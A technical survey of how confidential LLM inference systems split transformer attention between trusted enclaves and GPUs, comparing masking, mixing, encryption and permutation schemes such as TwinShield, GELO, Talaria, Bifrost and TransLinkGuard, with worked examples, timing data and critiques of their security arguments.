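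Slalom's number format, which TwinShield also uses, shows how large the conflict is. With a prime of 2²⁴ − 3 and 8 bits for fractions, the field covers values from about −32,768 to 32,768 if half of it represents negative numbers. Most uniform masks therefore have magnitudes in the thousands or tens of thousands. A mask of 10,000 would require the enclave to store e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with 4,343 digits. 64-bit floating point reaches only numbers with 309 digits, and about 2% of the possible masks have exponentials within its normal range.

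Wrapping causes a second error. In a linear layer, a masked value can wrap round the prime without harm because the whole calculation is modulo the prime. But the ordinary exponential function gives different results for numbers that are equal modulo the prime. Suppose the prime is 97, the score is 5 and the mask is 95. Their sum, 100, wraps round to 3, so the accelerator returns e³. Dividing by e⁹⁵ to remove the mask gives e⁻⁹² instead of e⁵, which is too small by a factor of e⁹⁷, or about 10⁴².

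Xue and colleagues draw the masks for their exponentials from the finite field. In describing the protocol, they do not explain how the exponentials stay within range or what happens when a masked score wraps around.

Smaller masks would keep the exponentials within range, but these masks would not be uniform over the field, so the millions of masked scores that a long prompt produces would leak information about the true scores.

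Floating-point masks avoid the conversion to whole numbers, but adding them to the data causes rounding errors. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. If the enclave adds a mask of 10,000,000 to 0.3, the sum rounds to 10,000,000, and subtracting the mask leaves zero. Larger masks hide the data better but cause larger rounding errors.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues accept this compromise for linear layers. They add random noise and set its size using differential privacy, a mathematical definition that limits how much an observer can learn. They choose a privacy level at which the rounding errors stay too small to affect the model's answers. The noise protects only the linear operations, while softmax and the other non-linear functions remain in the enclave.

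### The size of the score matrix

If softmax stays in the enclave and the accelerator computes QKᵀ, every score has to move from the accelerator to the enclave. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each head produces 36 million scores, so a layer with 32 heads produces about 1.15 billion. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.3 GB.

Chen and colleagues measured a transfer speed of about 15 GB/s between the GPU and the memory it shares with a TDX enclave. At that speed, one layer's attention scores take about 0.15 seconds to reach the enclave. The enclave then has to send back a matrix of attention weights of the same size, which the GPU multiplies by V. In a model with 32 layers, such as LLaMA-3 8B, these transfers take nearly 10 seconds in total for one prompt.

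This estimate leaves out the copy between shared memory and the enclave's private memory. Chen and colleagues measured that copy at up to 32 GB/s, a speed at which it would add about 0.07 seconds per crossing. Almost half of the scores are for later tokens, which the model ignores, so a program that skipped them could almost halve the traffic. Masking over a finite field would increase the traffic, because a number modulo Slalom's prime needs 24 bits instead of 16.

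The attention scores are much larger than the data that produce them. In LLaMA-3 8B, one layer's queries for 6,000 tokens take up about 49 MB, as does the attention output, but the scores computed in between take up 47 times as much. Shorter prompts cause far less traffic. At 1,000 tokens, one layer's scores would take up only 64 MB and transfer in about 4 milliseconds.

An unprotected GPU avoids most of this traffic, even within its own memory. *FlyWheel* (2026), a paper on computing attention on Google's TPU chips, explains how the widely used FlashAttention method does this. It processes the keys and values in blocks. For each query, it keeps only the largest score so far, a running sum of the exponentials and a running total of the weighted values. When it finds a larger score, it rescales the sum and the total. It never writes the full matrix of attention weights to the chip's main memory.

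Keeping softmax in the enclave breaks up this procedure, because the scores have to leave the accelerator before it can use the values. Running the whole procedure on the accelerator would avoid these transfers, but the enclave would then have to recover a combined result from masked data after a chain of products and exponentials. Chen and colleagues point out that existing masking schemes mostly suit single matrix products and do not directly support this. Their system, VeriAttn, runs the chain on the accelerator but does not hide the data.

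During decoding, each head produces only one row of scores per new token. With 6,000 earlier tokens and 32 heads, one layer produces 192,000 scores, or 384 KB, which take a few hundredths of a millisecond to transfer.

The KV cache becomes the larger burden. LLaMA-3 8B uses grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache by sharing keys and values between heads. Even so, the cache takes up 128 KB per token across the model's 32 layers, or about 0.8 GB for 6,000 tokens. Sending the whole cache to the GPU for each new token would take about 0.05 seconds, and this delay would grow as the answer became longer.

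### Measured bottlenecks

Two sets of measurements suggest that once a system has offloaded the linear layers, softmax is no longer a lightweight operation that an enclave can keep, although Zhou and colleagues classify it as one.

Xue and colleagues used Intel SGX on a Xeon Gold 6342 processor together with an NVIDIA A40 GPU. They tested two image models, ViT and CLIP, and two language models, BERT and LLaMA-7B. Their paper reports several shares of the running time, which refer to different totals:

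| Operation | Share of time | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attention products and softmax together | over 60% of the total | after the linear layers have moved to the GPU |
| Attention products | about 55% of execution time | profile of operations inside the enclave |
| Softmax | about 35% of execution time | profile of operations inside the enclave |
| Normalisation and activation functions | under 5% of execution time | profile of operations inside the enclave |
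| Softmax | about 64% of the total | 512 tokens, after linear operations have left the enclave |
| Exponentials | 92.9% of softmax time | softmax running in the enclave |

The two figures for softmax can both be correct. Xue and colleagues count attention products among the linear operations, so the 64% appears to describe a system that has already offloaded them. Softmax then takes a larger share of the remaining time.

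Their timings also show that offloading only the linear layers gives little speedup. BERT, an older language model, took 1.294 seconds to process a 128-token input when it ran entirely in the enclave. With the linear layers on the GPU and no integrity check, it took 0.858 seconds, 1.5 times as fast. Slalom's approach had sped up VGG16, an image network, by a factor of 13, although on different hardware.

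Offloading the linear layers also made BERT about 1.5 times as fast on the same processor outside the enclave, reducing the time from 0.492 to 0.318 seconds. SGX's limited memory therefore does not explain the small gain.

In the enclave, also offloading the attention products saved another 0.30 seconds, while offloading softmax instead of those products saved 0.33. Softmax therefore mattered slightly more in this test, although its share in the general profile is smaller. Xue and colleagues do not give the model or input length behind the 55% and 35% shares, so they may not apply to BERT at 128 tokens.

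Chen and colleagues studied longer texts on newer hardware, a TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processors and an NVIDIA H20 GPU. They profiled attention in LLaMA-3 8B on text from Wikipedia. The GPU computed the matrix products, and the enclave checked them and computed softmax. They did not mask the data, so the results show only how long the split itself takes.

As the prompt grew from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, the transfers and the enclave's softmax became major parts of the delay. The processors were also idle much of the time because each had to wait for the other to finish.

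For attention alone, this split was slower than using no GPU. Chen and colleagues compared both arrangements with VeriAttn on four models. At 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn was 3.05 to 3.49 times as fast as running attention entirely in the enclave, and 4.19 to 4.62 times as fast as the split. The split therefore took at least 20% longer than the enclave alone on every model. The split remained useful for the other layers, where the enclave has little to compute and the data are small.

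The exponentials were again the slower part. For a 6,000-token prompt on Qwen3-14B, the enclave took 2.34 seconds to recompute them and 0.41 seconds to recompute the product with V. This supports Xue and colleagues' 92.9% result, although that figure compares the exponentials only with the rest of softmax.

For decoding, Chen and colleagues stored keys and values in the enclave's protected memory instead of the GPU's. They compared computing attention in the enclave with computing it on the GPU, which first had to fetch the keys and values. The GPU could be slower, despite its faster arithmetic and memory, because each new token needs little calculation but a large transfer.

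A further test on the four models limited the GPU's cache to 2,000 tokens and extended the text to 10,000. The split again took longer than running attention in the enclave alone. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, and a 10,000-token cache for LLaMA-3 8B takes about 1.3 GB, so the hardware did not require such a tight limit for a single user. The result is more relevant to a server that holds long texts for many users at once. If the whole cache fits on the GPU and the protection scheme allows it to stay there, most of these transfers disappear.

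## Which parts of attention do existing systems keep in the enclave?

How a system divides attention between the enclave and the accelerator depends on which secret it protects. The queries, keys, values and scores all come from the user's text, so systems that protect the text usually keep the scores and softmax in the enclave and offload only multiplications by fixed weights. GELO (Belikov and Fedotov) and Talaria, a system for cloud services presented in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), both do this. *Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly but encrypts the offloaded data.

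A system that protects only the weights can compute the attention products outside the enclave, because they contain no weights. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) runs the scores and softmax undisguised on the GPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) also protects the weights but keeps the attention products in the enclave.

| System | Protected secret | Q, K and V projections | Scores and softmax | Feed-forward matrices |
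|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELO | user's text | accelerator, on mixed data | enclave | enclave |
| Talaria | user's text and weights | accelerator, on masked data | enclave | accelerator, on masked data |
| Bifrost | user's text | accelerator, on encrypted data | softmax in the enclave | accelerator, on encrypted data |
| TransLinkGuard | weights | accelerator, with shuffled weights | accelerator, undisguised | accelerator, with shuffled weights |
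| SecureInfer | weights | enclave | attention products in the enclave | enclave |

Keeping the attention scores inside the enclave avoids the largest transfers, but the trusted side then has to compute attention itself, which is slow on a CPU. GELO and Talaria both assume that the trusted side has its own GPU.

### GELO: mixing the tokens of a batch

GELO hides the hidden states H by mixing their rows. For each batch, the enclave draws a secret random matrix A with one row and one column per token, and computes U = AH. Each row of U is a weighted sum of the hidden states of all the tokens in the batch. The accelerator multiplies U by the weights W, and the enclave multiplies the result by the inverse of A:

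A⁻¹(UW) = A⁻¹(AHW) = HW

The enclave does not need to precompute a product such as Slalom's RW, because A acts on the rows and W on the columns, so the order in which they are applied does not change the result.

For example, suppose two tokens have the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the weights are (2, 1). The correct results are 4 and 7. If the rows of A are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the accelerator receives (3, 2) and (1, −1) and returns 8 and 1. The enclave computes 0.6·8 − 0.8·1 = 4 and 0.8·8 + 0.6·1 = 7.

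The matrix in this example is orthogonal, which means that its inverse is its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The enclave therefore gets the inverse without any calculation, and unmixing does not magnify the accelerator's rounding errors. But an orthogonal matrix also leaks information. Since AᵀA is the identity matrix,

UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH

The accelerator can compute UᵀU, so it can also obtain HᵀH, which contains the sum of squares of each column of H and the dot product of each pair of columns. In the example, the sum of squares of the first column is 1² + 3² = 10 in H and 3² + 1² = 10 in U. The dot product of the two columns is 5 in both matrices.

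HᵀH shows how the features vary together across the batch, though it does not contain any single token's hidden state. To see how much this could help an attacker, Belikov and Fedotov examined 3.5 million hidden states from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B. Nearly all the vectors had about the same length, and most of their variation lay in roughly 123 of the 4,096 dimensions. HᵀH reveals those dimensions, so an attacker could try to unmix a much smaller set of numbers.

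One of the two proposed remedies is to use a general invertible matrix A, for which AᵀA is not the identity. The enclave must then compute an inverse for every batch, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens. It must also reject matrices that would magnify rounding errors too much.

The other remedy keeps A orthogonal but adds random "shield" vectors to the batch before mixing. The accelerator then obtains HᵀH + SᵀS, where S holds the secret shields. In the example, a shield of (20, −30) would change the first sum of squares from 10 to 410 and the product of the columns from 5 to −595. The shields take the place of real tokens, but Belikov and Fedotov found that it was enough for them to fill about 5% of the rows if they were 4 to 10 times as long as an average hidden state.

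They tested the shields against blind source separation, a family of methods that use statistics to separate mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording of several speakers. They scored each reconstructed vector by its cosine similarity to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. With weak shields or none, the best method reached a median of 0.42 to 0.53. When the shields were only as long as an average hidden state, the top 5% of reconstructions scored about 0.97 or higher in batches of at least 256 tokens. With shields ten times as long, the threshold for the top 5% fell below 0.28. These batches contained no repeated tokens.

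Knowing part of the batch did not help the attacker much either. Reconstructions of the unknown tokens got worse as the number of known tokens rose to 100, and improved only when the attacker knew more than 90% of the batch. Combining ten batches did not improve the results, because each batch had its own A. Belikov and Fedotov acknowledge that an attacker with enough exact hidden states from one batch could calculate A and unmix the rest of it.

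To further guard against this, GELO mixes requests from different users in one batch and adds random tokens if someone floods the system with known ones. It also computes the first few layers and the last one entirely on the trusted side.

The designers ran all these tests themselves. They also argue theoretically that many pairs of A and H produce the same U, so U alone does not determine H. They state that this is "not a cryptographic proof", and it does not rule out an attack by someone who knows more about what hidden states usually look like.

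GELO also leaves much of the model on the trusted side. Belikov and Fedotov write that GELO offloads about 76% of the linear-algebra cost in a typical Llama 2 7B configuration. That figure seems to exclude the feed-forward matrices, because they hold two thirds of the weights in each layer, while the Q, K and V projections hold only a quarter.

### Talaria: masks from a public base

Talaria runs normalisation, attention scores, softmax and the choice of the next token in the enclave, and stores the KV cache there. Every operation that uses weights runs on an ordinary GPU. The enclave is a confidential virtual machine that the cloud provider supplies and the client checks by remote attestation. Talaria protects the prompt and the response from the provider, and the provider's weights from the client.

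Because the enclave works for the client, it must not hold the weights, so it cannot multiply a mask by W as Slalom's enclave does. Huang and colleagues instead use a method like the one Bruhns and colleagues proposed for Slalom. During setup, the GPU multiplies m random vectors, called the public base, by W. For each new token, the enclave uses fresh secret coefficients to combine the vectors and their products.

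For example, suppose the base contains only the vector (1, 3) and the weights are (2, 4), so the GPU returns 14 for it. The secret input is (3, 5), and the correct result is 26. If the enclave draws the coefficient 5, the mask is (5, 15) and the correction is 70. The GPU receives (8, 20) and returns 96, and the enclave subtracts 70 to get 26.

Neither side has enough information to recover the other's secret completely. The client's side knows that the first weight plus three times the second is 14, which is true of (2, 4) but also of (5, 3) and (8, 2). The provider knows that the mask is some multiple of (1, 3), so it can cancel the mask by computing 3·8 − 20 = 4. It learns that three times the first input minus the second is 4, but not what the two inputs are.

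Using more base vectors masks more directions of the data but reveals more about the weights. If the number of base vectors, m, equaled the hidden-state length, d, the client's side could generally work out the weights exactly. Huang and colleagues use m = d/2 by default, which makes the stored products half as large as the weights. With this setting, the enclave needs 8.3 GB for Qwen3-8B with a 256-token input, compared with 16.2 GB for running the whole model inside.

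Talaria's formal goal is that the provider cannot efficiently distinguish two prompts of the same length whose responses also have the same length. Huang and colleagues show that this holds if each mask is fresh and covers every direction, so that it looks like uniform random numbers. But masks built from fewer than d vectors cannot cover every direction, as the example shows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that Talaria "does not claim full-space perfect hiding" in that case. The evidence that prompts stay secret in the system as built is therefore mainly experimental.

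The main experiment used TokenInfer, an attack that trains a neural network to identify tokens from a model's intermediate data. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 80% of each of four datasets for training and treated the rest as private prompts. The datasets included patient notes and prompts for an image generator. On unprotected data from Qwen3-8B, TokenInfer recovered 97.56% of prompt tokens and 97.51% of response tokens on average. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34% and 1.25%, respectively. Two other attacks did no better against Talaria.

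They also tested the part of the data that the masks do not cover. They removed the masked directions and ran TokenInfer on what remained:

| Size of the base | Prompt tokens recovered (image-generator prompts) |
|---|---|
| m = 0.9d | 1.16% |
| m = 0.5d | 1.24% |
| m = 0.25d | 2.44% |
| m = 0.05d | 5.44% |
| m = 0.01d | 6.35% |
| No protection | 96.87% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. With m = 0.01d, the masks cover only 1% of the directions and the attacker has exact values for the other 99%, yet TokenInfer recovered few tokens. This may be because the attack was poorly suited to partial data. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained it for this test, so the low figures at m = 0.5d do not prove that the uncovered half contains little information.

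Huang and colleagues did not test any attacks on the weights. Their claim that the weights stay secret depends on the algebra and several conditions: the provider must never release products with a second base for the same matrix, the client must not be able to read intermediate values inside the enclave, and nobody may know enough about the weights' structure to single out the right solution. Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider follows the protocol, and they exclude side channels and physical attacks.

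The experiments also support keeping the first layers in the enclave, as GELO does. TokenInfer recovered 98–99% of tokens from the unprotected data sent to the GPU in the first layer, compared with 83–84% in the tenth.

### Bifrost: encrypting the offloaded layers

Bifrost uses homomorphic encryption instead of masks. Its accelerator computes the projections and feed-forward matrix multiplications on data encrypted with CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Only a CPU enclave has the key. The accelerator, its memory, its drivers and the rest of the host's software are untrusted.

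The enclave decrypts the results, applies softmax and the other non-linear functions, and updates the KV cache. Chen and colleagues also assign "attention-side control logic" to Bifrost's enclave, but this phrase does not make clear which processor multiplies the queries by the keys.

Bifrost also uses its enclave to refresh homomorphically encrypted numbers, which can go through only a limited number of operations before they need refreshing. This is slow on a computer without the key, but the enclave has the key, so it decrypts the numbers and encrypts them again.

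A variant called Bifrost+ processes the whole prompt inside the enclave and uses encrypted offloading only for decoding. Prefill is where a CPU is slowest relative to a GPU, so this choice suggests that encrypted arithmetic is even slower than running prefill on the CPU.

Bifrost claims that the accelerator handles only encrypted data. If so, their secrecy depends on CKKS and on the enclave keeping the key secret. Unlike GELO, Bifrost does not have to assume that hidden states are hard to unmix.

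### TransLinkGuard: attention in the clear

Once the model has computed Q, K and V, computing softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V uses no weights. A system that protects only the weights can therefore leave this step on the GPU, as long as the surrounding data do not reveal them. Anyone with enough inputs to a linear layer and the matching outputs can solve for its weights, which is why Huang and colleagues forbid the client to read Talaria's intermediate values.

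TransLinkGuard meets this condition by shuffling the weights and the data in matching ways. Each layer has a secret permutation π, which puts the rows of its weight matrices in a different order. The layer works correctly only if its input has the same order. The two permutations then cancel:

(xπ)(πᵀW_Q) = xW_Q = Q

For example, the input (3, 5) and the weights (2, 4) give 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. If the GPU holds the weights as (4, 2), the unshuffled input gives the wrong answer, 22. With the shuffled input (5, 3), the GPU gets 5·4 + 3·2 = 26.

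The same cancellation gives the true K and V, so the GPU computes the true scores and softmax without using the enclave. TransLinkGuard also shuffles the columns of the output projection, so the attention result leaves the layer in the secret order again. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses permutations to protect user data as well as weights.

The enclave intervenes in the feed-forward part, between attention in one layer and attention in the next:

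1. The GPU multiplies the data by the first feed-forward matrix and applies the non-linear function.
2. The enclave adds a mask to the result and puts the sum in a secret order.
3. The GPU multiplies it by the second feed-forward matrix, whose rows have the matching order.
4. The enclave removes the mask's effect, puts the data in the order that the next layer requires and normalises them.

Shuffling in step 2 also protects the mask. The GPU already has the unmasked data from step 1, so without shuffling, an attacker could find the mask by subtraction. Li and colleagues calculated that the enclave's work adds about 0.01% to the arithmetic of LLaMA2-7B.

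In TransLinkGuard, anyone who can read the GPU's memory can see the true queries, keys, values and attention weights for the user's text, as well as every number in the weight matrices, though in shuffled order. Knowing Q does not by itself undo the shuffling, because solving for the weight matrices from Q and the shuffled input gives only the shuffled matrices that the GPU already holds. TransLinkGuard was not designed to keep prompts secret, and it would not protect a cloud customer who needs that.

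Li and colleagues argue that an attacker has only a 1 in d! chance of guessing a layer's permutation, where d is 4,096 in LLaMA. They also tested attackers who copied everything on the GPU and then trained the copy on a small amount of data, such as 1% of the original training set. Across five models, these copies were on average 1.01 times as accurate as copies made without access to any of the weights. The ratio was 1.73 for SOTER and 2.23 for ShadowNet, both of which they adapted to transformers, and 2.50 with no protection.

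In a further test, attackers who knew the design tried to train a replacement for the enclave's part. On the GSM8k math questions, their copy of LLaMA2-7B scored 5.3%, compared with 42.7% for the original and 1.0% for a copy made without access to the weights. Neither test covers an attacker who calculates the permutations without guessing or training. Saini and colleagues later used this approach to break a system similar to TransLinkGuard.

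### SecureInfer: attention products inside SGX

SecureInfer also protects the weights on phones and other devices that the attacker can use, but it keeps much more in the enclave. According to its list of components, the Q, K and V projections, the attention products and the feed-forward matrices all run inside SGX. The LoRA adapters, small matrices that adapt a model to a new task, also run there. The GPU handles the embedding layer, the activation functions and simple additions and multiplications.

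Nayan and colleagues justify this by identifying information that helps an attacker copy a model. They cite earlier work on how attention scores and KV caches reveal a model's internal behaviour, and they consider the projections and LoRA adapters especially vulnerable. They treat the attention data as sensitive too, whereas Li and colleagues disguise the weights but leave those data exposed.

Their paper is inconsistent about which layers run in the enclave. The abstract puts the non-linear layers there and has the GPU perform "other linear operations" on encrypted data, but the list of components puts activation functions on the GPU and the main linear layers in the SGX enclave. It does not list softmax separately. If the list is right, the GPU would do little of the heavy arithmetic.

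Nayan and colleagues built a prototype from a customised four-layer LLaMA-2 and tested it against an attacker who sends queries to the model and trains a smaller one on the answers. The copy matched 82.6% of the original's tokens without protection and 56.4% with SecureInfer. But SecureInfer adds small random changes to the model's outputs, and these could account for the whole improvement. The attacker in this test never reads the accelerator's memory, so the result does not show whether keeping the attention products in SGX makes the weights any safer.

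## Can attention products and exponentials be masked?

TwinShield, which Xue and colleagues published in July 2025, masks both attention products and exponentials. Its OutAttnMult protocol offloads the product of two secret matrices, and its OutSoftMax protocol offloads the exponentials in softmax. With the linear layers also offloaded, about 87% of the computation runs on the accelerator.

The products stay secret only if the accelerator cannot work out how they were shuffled. Masking the exponentials can hide the scores completely only if the masks are uniform over a finite field, and the exponentials of most such masks are too large or too small for ordinary number formats. Multiplication triples, an older method, hide both factors of a product completely but need two machines that do not collude.

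TwinShield protects the user's data from the server. Its linear layers work as in Slalom, so the accelerator holds the weights in plaintext. Xue and colleagues promise to protect both the model and the data, but under their threat model, the model is protected only from the client, who should learn nothing about it beyond its answers.

### OutAttnMult, step by step

If the enclave adds a mask R to the queries Q and a mask S to the keys K, it later has to subtract the cross terms QSᵀ and RKᵀ, which take as much work as the product itself. OutAttnMult makes the accelerator compute them too, without telling it which numbers are masks:

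1. Before the input arrives, the enclave draws R, S and two secret numbers a and b. It computes aR and bS.
2. When Q and K are ready, the enclave adds the masks. It places the rows of aR beneath those of Q + R, and the columns of bSᵀ beside those of (K + S)ᵀ.
3. It shuffles the rows of the first enlarged matrix and the columns of the second, using two secret permutations.
4. The accelerator multiplies the two enlarged matrices.
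5. The enclave puts the rows and columns of the result back in order and obtains four blocks:

| | (K + S)ᵀ | bSᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| **Q + R** | (Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ | b(Q + R)Sᵀ |
| **aR** | aR(K + S)ᵀ | abRSᵀ |

The enclave divides the bottom right block by ab to get RSᵀ. It divides the top right block by b and subtracts RSᵀ, which leaves QSᵀ. It divides the bottom left block by a and subtracts RSᵀ, which leaves RKᵀ. Finally, it subtracts all three terms from the top left block to get QKᵀ.

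For example, take the query 3 and the key 5 with the masks 7 and 11, and let a = 2 and b = 3. The accelerator receives 10 and 14 for the query side, and 16 and 33 for the key side. It returns the four products 160, 330, 224 and 462. The enclave computes

462 / 6 = 77,  330 / 3 − 77 = 33,  224 / 2 − 77 = 35

and then 160 − 33 − 35 − 77 = 15, the correct score.

TwinShield uses finite-field arithmetic, where dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. Modulo 97, the inverse of 3 is 65, because 3·65 = 195, which is 1 modulo 97. The accelerator would return 39 instead of 330, and the enclave would compute 39·65 = 2,535, which is 13 modulo 97. This matches ordinary division, because 330/3 = 110, which is also 13 modulo 97.

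In the first version of the paper, the equation for the four blocks mistakenly swaps two factors, putting a in the top right block and b in the bottom left. Xue and colleagues' definitions of the enlarged matrices give the opposite, as does their earlier description, in which the enclave multiplies the block containing QSᵀ by 1/b. The mistake does not affect the method itself, but an enclave that followed the printed equation would divide 330 by 2 and get 165 instead of 110.

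Xue and colleagues also use OutAttnMult for the second attention product, with the softmax weights in place of Q and the values in place of Kᵀ. ShadowNet, the older system for image networks on phones, hides its masks similarly, by placing random kernels among the disguised ones. However, ShadowNet masks fixed weights, whereas OutAttnMult masks two matrices that change with every input.

### Work inside and outside the enclave

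If Q is m by n and Kᵀ is n by p, the enlarged matrices are 2m by n and n by 2p, and their product is 2m by 2p. The accelerator therefore does four times as many multiplications as the plain product requires. The table gives the counts for one head of BERT with 128 tokens and queries of length 64, and for one head of a larger model with 6,000 tokens and queries of length 128.

| Step | Processor | Multiplications | 128 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
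|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the masks, in advance | enclave | mn + np | 16,384 | 1.5 million |
| Multiplying the enlarged matrices | accelerator | 4mnp | 4.2 million | 18.4 billion |
| Removing a and b from three blocks | enclave | 3mp | 49,152 | 108 million |
| Plain product, for comparison | either | mnp | 1.0 million | 4.6 billion |

The enclave also performs mn + np additions to apply the masks and 5mp to recover the result.

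Xue and colleagues state that the recovery takes on the order of mn + np multiplications. This is too low for long prompts, because the enclave rescales three blocks that each measure m by p. With 6,000 tokens, the rescaling takes 108 million multiplications, while their formula gives 1.5 million. Even so, once the input has arrived, the enclave does only 3/n of the multiplications in the plain product, which is 4.7% for BERT and 2.3% for the larger model. This share depends on n, the length of a query vector, and stays the same as the prompt grows.

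The preparation also takes much less work than Slalom's, because the accelerator computes RSᵀ along with everything else and the enclave only has to draw and scale the masks.

These savings apply when the model processes many tokens at once. During decoding there is one new query, so m is 1. With 6,000 earlier tokens and keys of length 128, the plain product takes 768,000 multiplications, and scaling a fresh mask for all the keys takes as many. Xue and colleagues do not describe decoding or a KV cache.

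### How OutAttnMult hides the queries and keys

The security argument for OutAttnMult has two parts, the first of which concerns single rows. R is uniform over the finite field, so Q + R is Q encrypted with a one-time pad. The scaled mask aR is also uniform, because multiplying a uniform number by a non-zero constant leaves it uniform. A row seen alone therefore reveals neither the query nor whether it contains one.

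But the accelerator receives both kinds of row, and both contain R. If it knew which rows belonged together and what a was, it could recover R and then Q. The second part of the argument is therefore a count of the possible arrangements. Xue and colleagues express the security level as

log(d · (2m)!)

where 2m is the number of rows in the enlarged matrix and d is the number of possible values for a. They report about 13,471 bits for BERT with 128 tokens and an 8-bit scalar. The formula actually gives 1,692 bits, since 256! is about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ and the scalar adds 8 bits. The higher figure seems to come from multiplying by 8 instead of adding it. Both are far above the 128 bits that cryptographers usually require against guessing.

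The two parts offer different kinds of protection. With a one-time pad, every matrix remains possible, so no amount of computation helps an attacker. Over TwinShield's field, a 128 by 64 matrix has about 2^196,608 possible values. An attacker who sees the enlarged matrix has at most one candidate for each arrangement and scalar, or about 2^1,692 by the formula. That is far too many to try, but the count does not rule out a faster way to find the right one.

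A large number of possible keys does not prove that a scheme is secure. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, or about 2⁸⁸, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others. The 1 in d! argument for TransLinkGuard's permutations also relies on the number of possible keys, so it does not show that the permutations are secure.

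In an appendix, Xue and colleagues try to show more than a large number of possibilities. They define a "feasible set" of every matrix that the enclave could have turned into what the accelerator receives, and state that the attacker cannot tell its members apart. Their theorem gives each member the same probability. This holds only if all of them were equally likely to begin with, but real queries come from a trained model and follow patterns. The proof does not account for what the attacker knows about those patterns.

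The proof depends on two lemmas. The first is that the accelerator cannot reconstruct the scores because it does not know the transformations the enclave applies to them. Xue and colleagues write that this "is postulated", so it is an assumption. The second is that the accelerator cannot distinguish masks from masked data, which they infer from the one-time pad and the shuffle.

The appendix also covers a stronger version with a different scalar for each row. An attacker would have to pick out the real rows, match each with its mask, guess every scalar and restore the order. The probability of getting everything right by chance is

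1/C(2n, n) · (1/n)ⁿ · (1/2L)ⁿ · 1/n!

where n is now the number of rows, C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n rows out of 2n, and the scalars are whole numbers between −L and L. With 128 rows and L = 128, this comes to about 2,888 bits. The enclave can raise the figure further by adding random rows, at the price of a larger multiplication. This version, too, relies on a count.

Xue and colleagues do not reduce OutAttnMult to a known hard problem. Bruhns and colleagues, by comparison, tied the secrecy of their masks for linear layers to the subset sum problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

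### OutSoftMax, step by step

OutSoftMax uses the identity

eˣ = eˣ⁻ʳ · eʳ

Before the input arrives, the enclave draws a random mask r for every score and computes eʳ. When it has the scores, it subtracts the mask from each score x and sends x − r to the accelerator, which returns eˣ⁻ʳ. The enclave multiplies this by eʳ to get eˣ. For x = 1 and r = 0.4, the accelerator receives 0.6 and returns 1.822. The enclave multiplies this by 1.492 and gets 2.718, which is e¹.

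For a row with the scores 2, 1 and 0, the calculation could look like this:

| Score x | Mask r | Accelerator receives x − r | Accelerator returns eˣ⁻ʳ | Enclave's prepared eʳ | Product eˣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 4.482 | 7.389 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.822 | 1.492 | 2.718 |
| 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 2.014 | 0.497 | 1.000 |

The enclave adds up the last column and divides each entry by the sum to get the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It does both steps itself because each of the accelerator's results contains a different mask.

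For n scores, the accelerator computes n exponentials. After the input arrives, the enclave performs n subtractions, n multiplications, n additions and n divisions, all of which are much quicker than exponentials.

The enclave still computes as many exponentials as before, one for each mask, but it computes them in advance. In Xue and colleagues' breakdown for 256 tokens, this preparation took 5.8 milliseconds of enclave time, and the rest of the enclave's work took 1.2 milliseconds. OutSoftMax therefore shortens the user's wait if the enclave has idle time between requests. On a server that is always busy, the preparation would take enclave time away from requests, as it does in Slalom.

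Each score needs a fresh mask. A 6,000-token prompt produces 36 million scores per head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 37 billion prepared exponentials. At four bytes each, they would fill 147 GB. Skipping the scores for later tokens would almost halve this. The largest matrices in Xue and colleagues' benchmark of OutSoftMax were 1,024 by 1,024, or only about 1 million scores each.

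The two protocols also move a lot of data. For each head, they transfer eight matrices the size of the score matrix, compared with two if the enclave computes softmax on unmasked scores and the accelerator does the products. OutAttnMult returns a result four times as large as the score matrix. OutSoftMax sends the masked scores to the accelerator and returns the exponentials. For the product with V, the enclave sends the masked weights and a scaled mask of the same size. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier systems that split transformers between an enclave and a GPU for ignoring the time such transfers take.

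### Number formats and the secrecy of the scores

Xue and colleagues base the secrecy of OutSoftMax on additive secret sharing, which splits a secret into two random-looking parts that add up to it. The accelerator has x − r and the enclave keeps r. Neither part alone reveals anything about x, and the exponential that the accelerator returns gives it no new information, because it computed the exponential from x − r. If the masks are uniform and the enclave uses each one only once, this argument shows that x is completely hidden, without having to count arrangements.

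Uniform masks require a finite field, however, where the identity behind OutSoftMax fails once x − r wraps round the prime.

The paper specifies part of the number format. The scores and masks for OutSoftMax are elements of the finite field, and Xue and colleagues use Slalom's number format for the system as a whole. Rounding a score to eight fractional bits changes it by at most 1/512, which changes its exponential by at most about 0.2%.

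This format also limits the scores before they reach softmax. Q and K each have eight fractional bits, so their product has 16, which limits scores to between about −128 and 128. A score outside this range would wrap around and reach softmax as a different number.

Xue and colleagues do not specify a format for the exponentials. A number such as 1.822 is not an element of the field, so the accelerator has to convert the masked score into an ordinary number at some point and return the result in another format. They also do not say how the enclave stores eʳ, whether r comes from a smaller range than the whole field, or whether the enclave subtracts the largest score in each row.

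The security argument holds for masks drawn from the whole field, but most of their exponentials fall outside the range of ordinary number formats. Small masks, like those in the example above, give correct results but leak information about the scores.

Xue and colleagues compare the accuracy of the original models with that of versions that use the whole-number format. They do not mention masked exponentials in that comparison, so the published figures do not settle the question.

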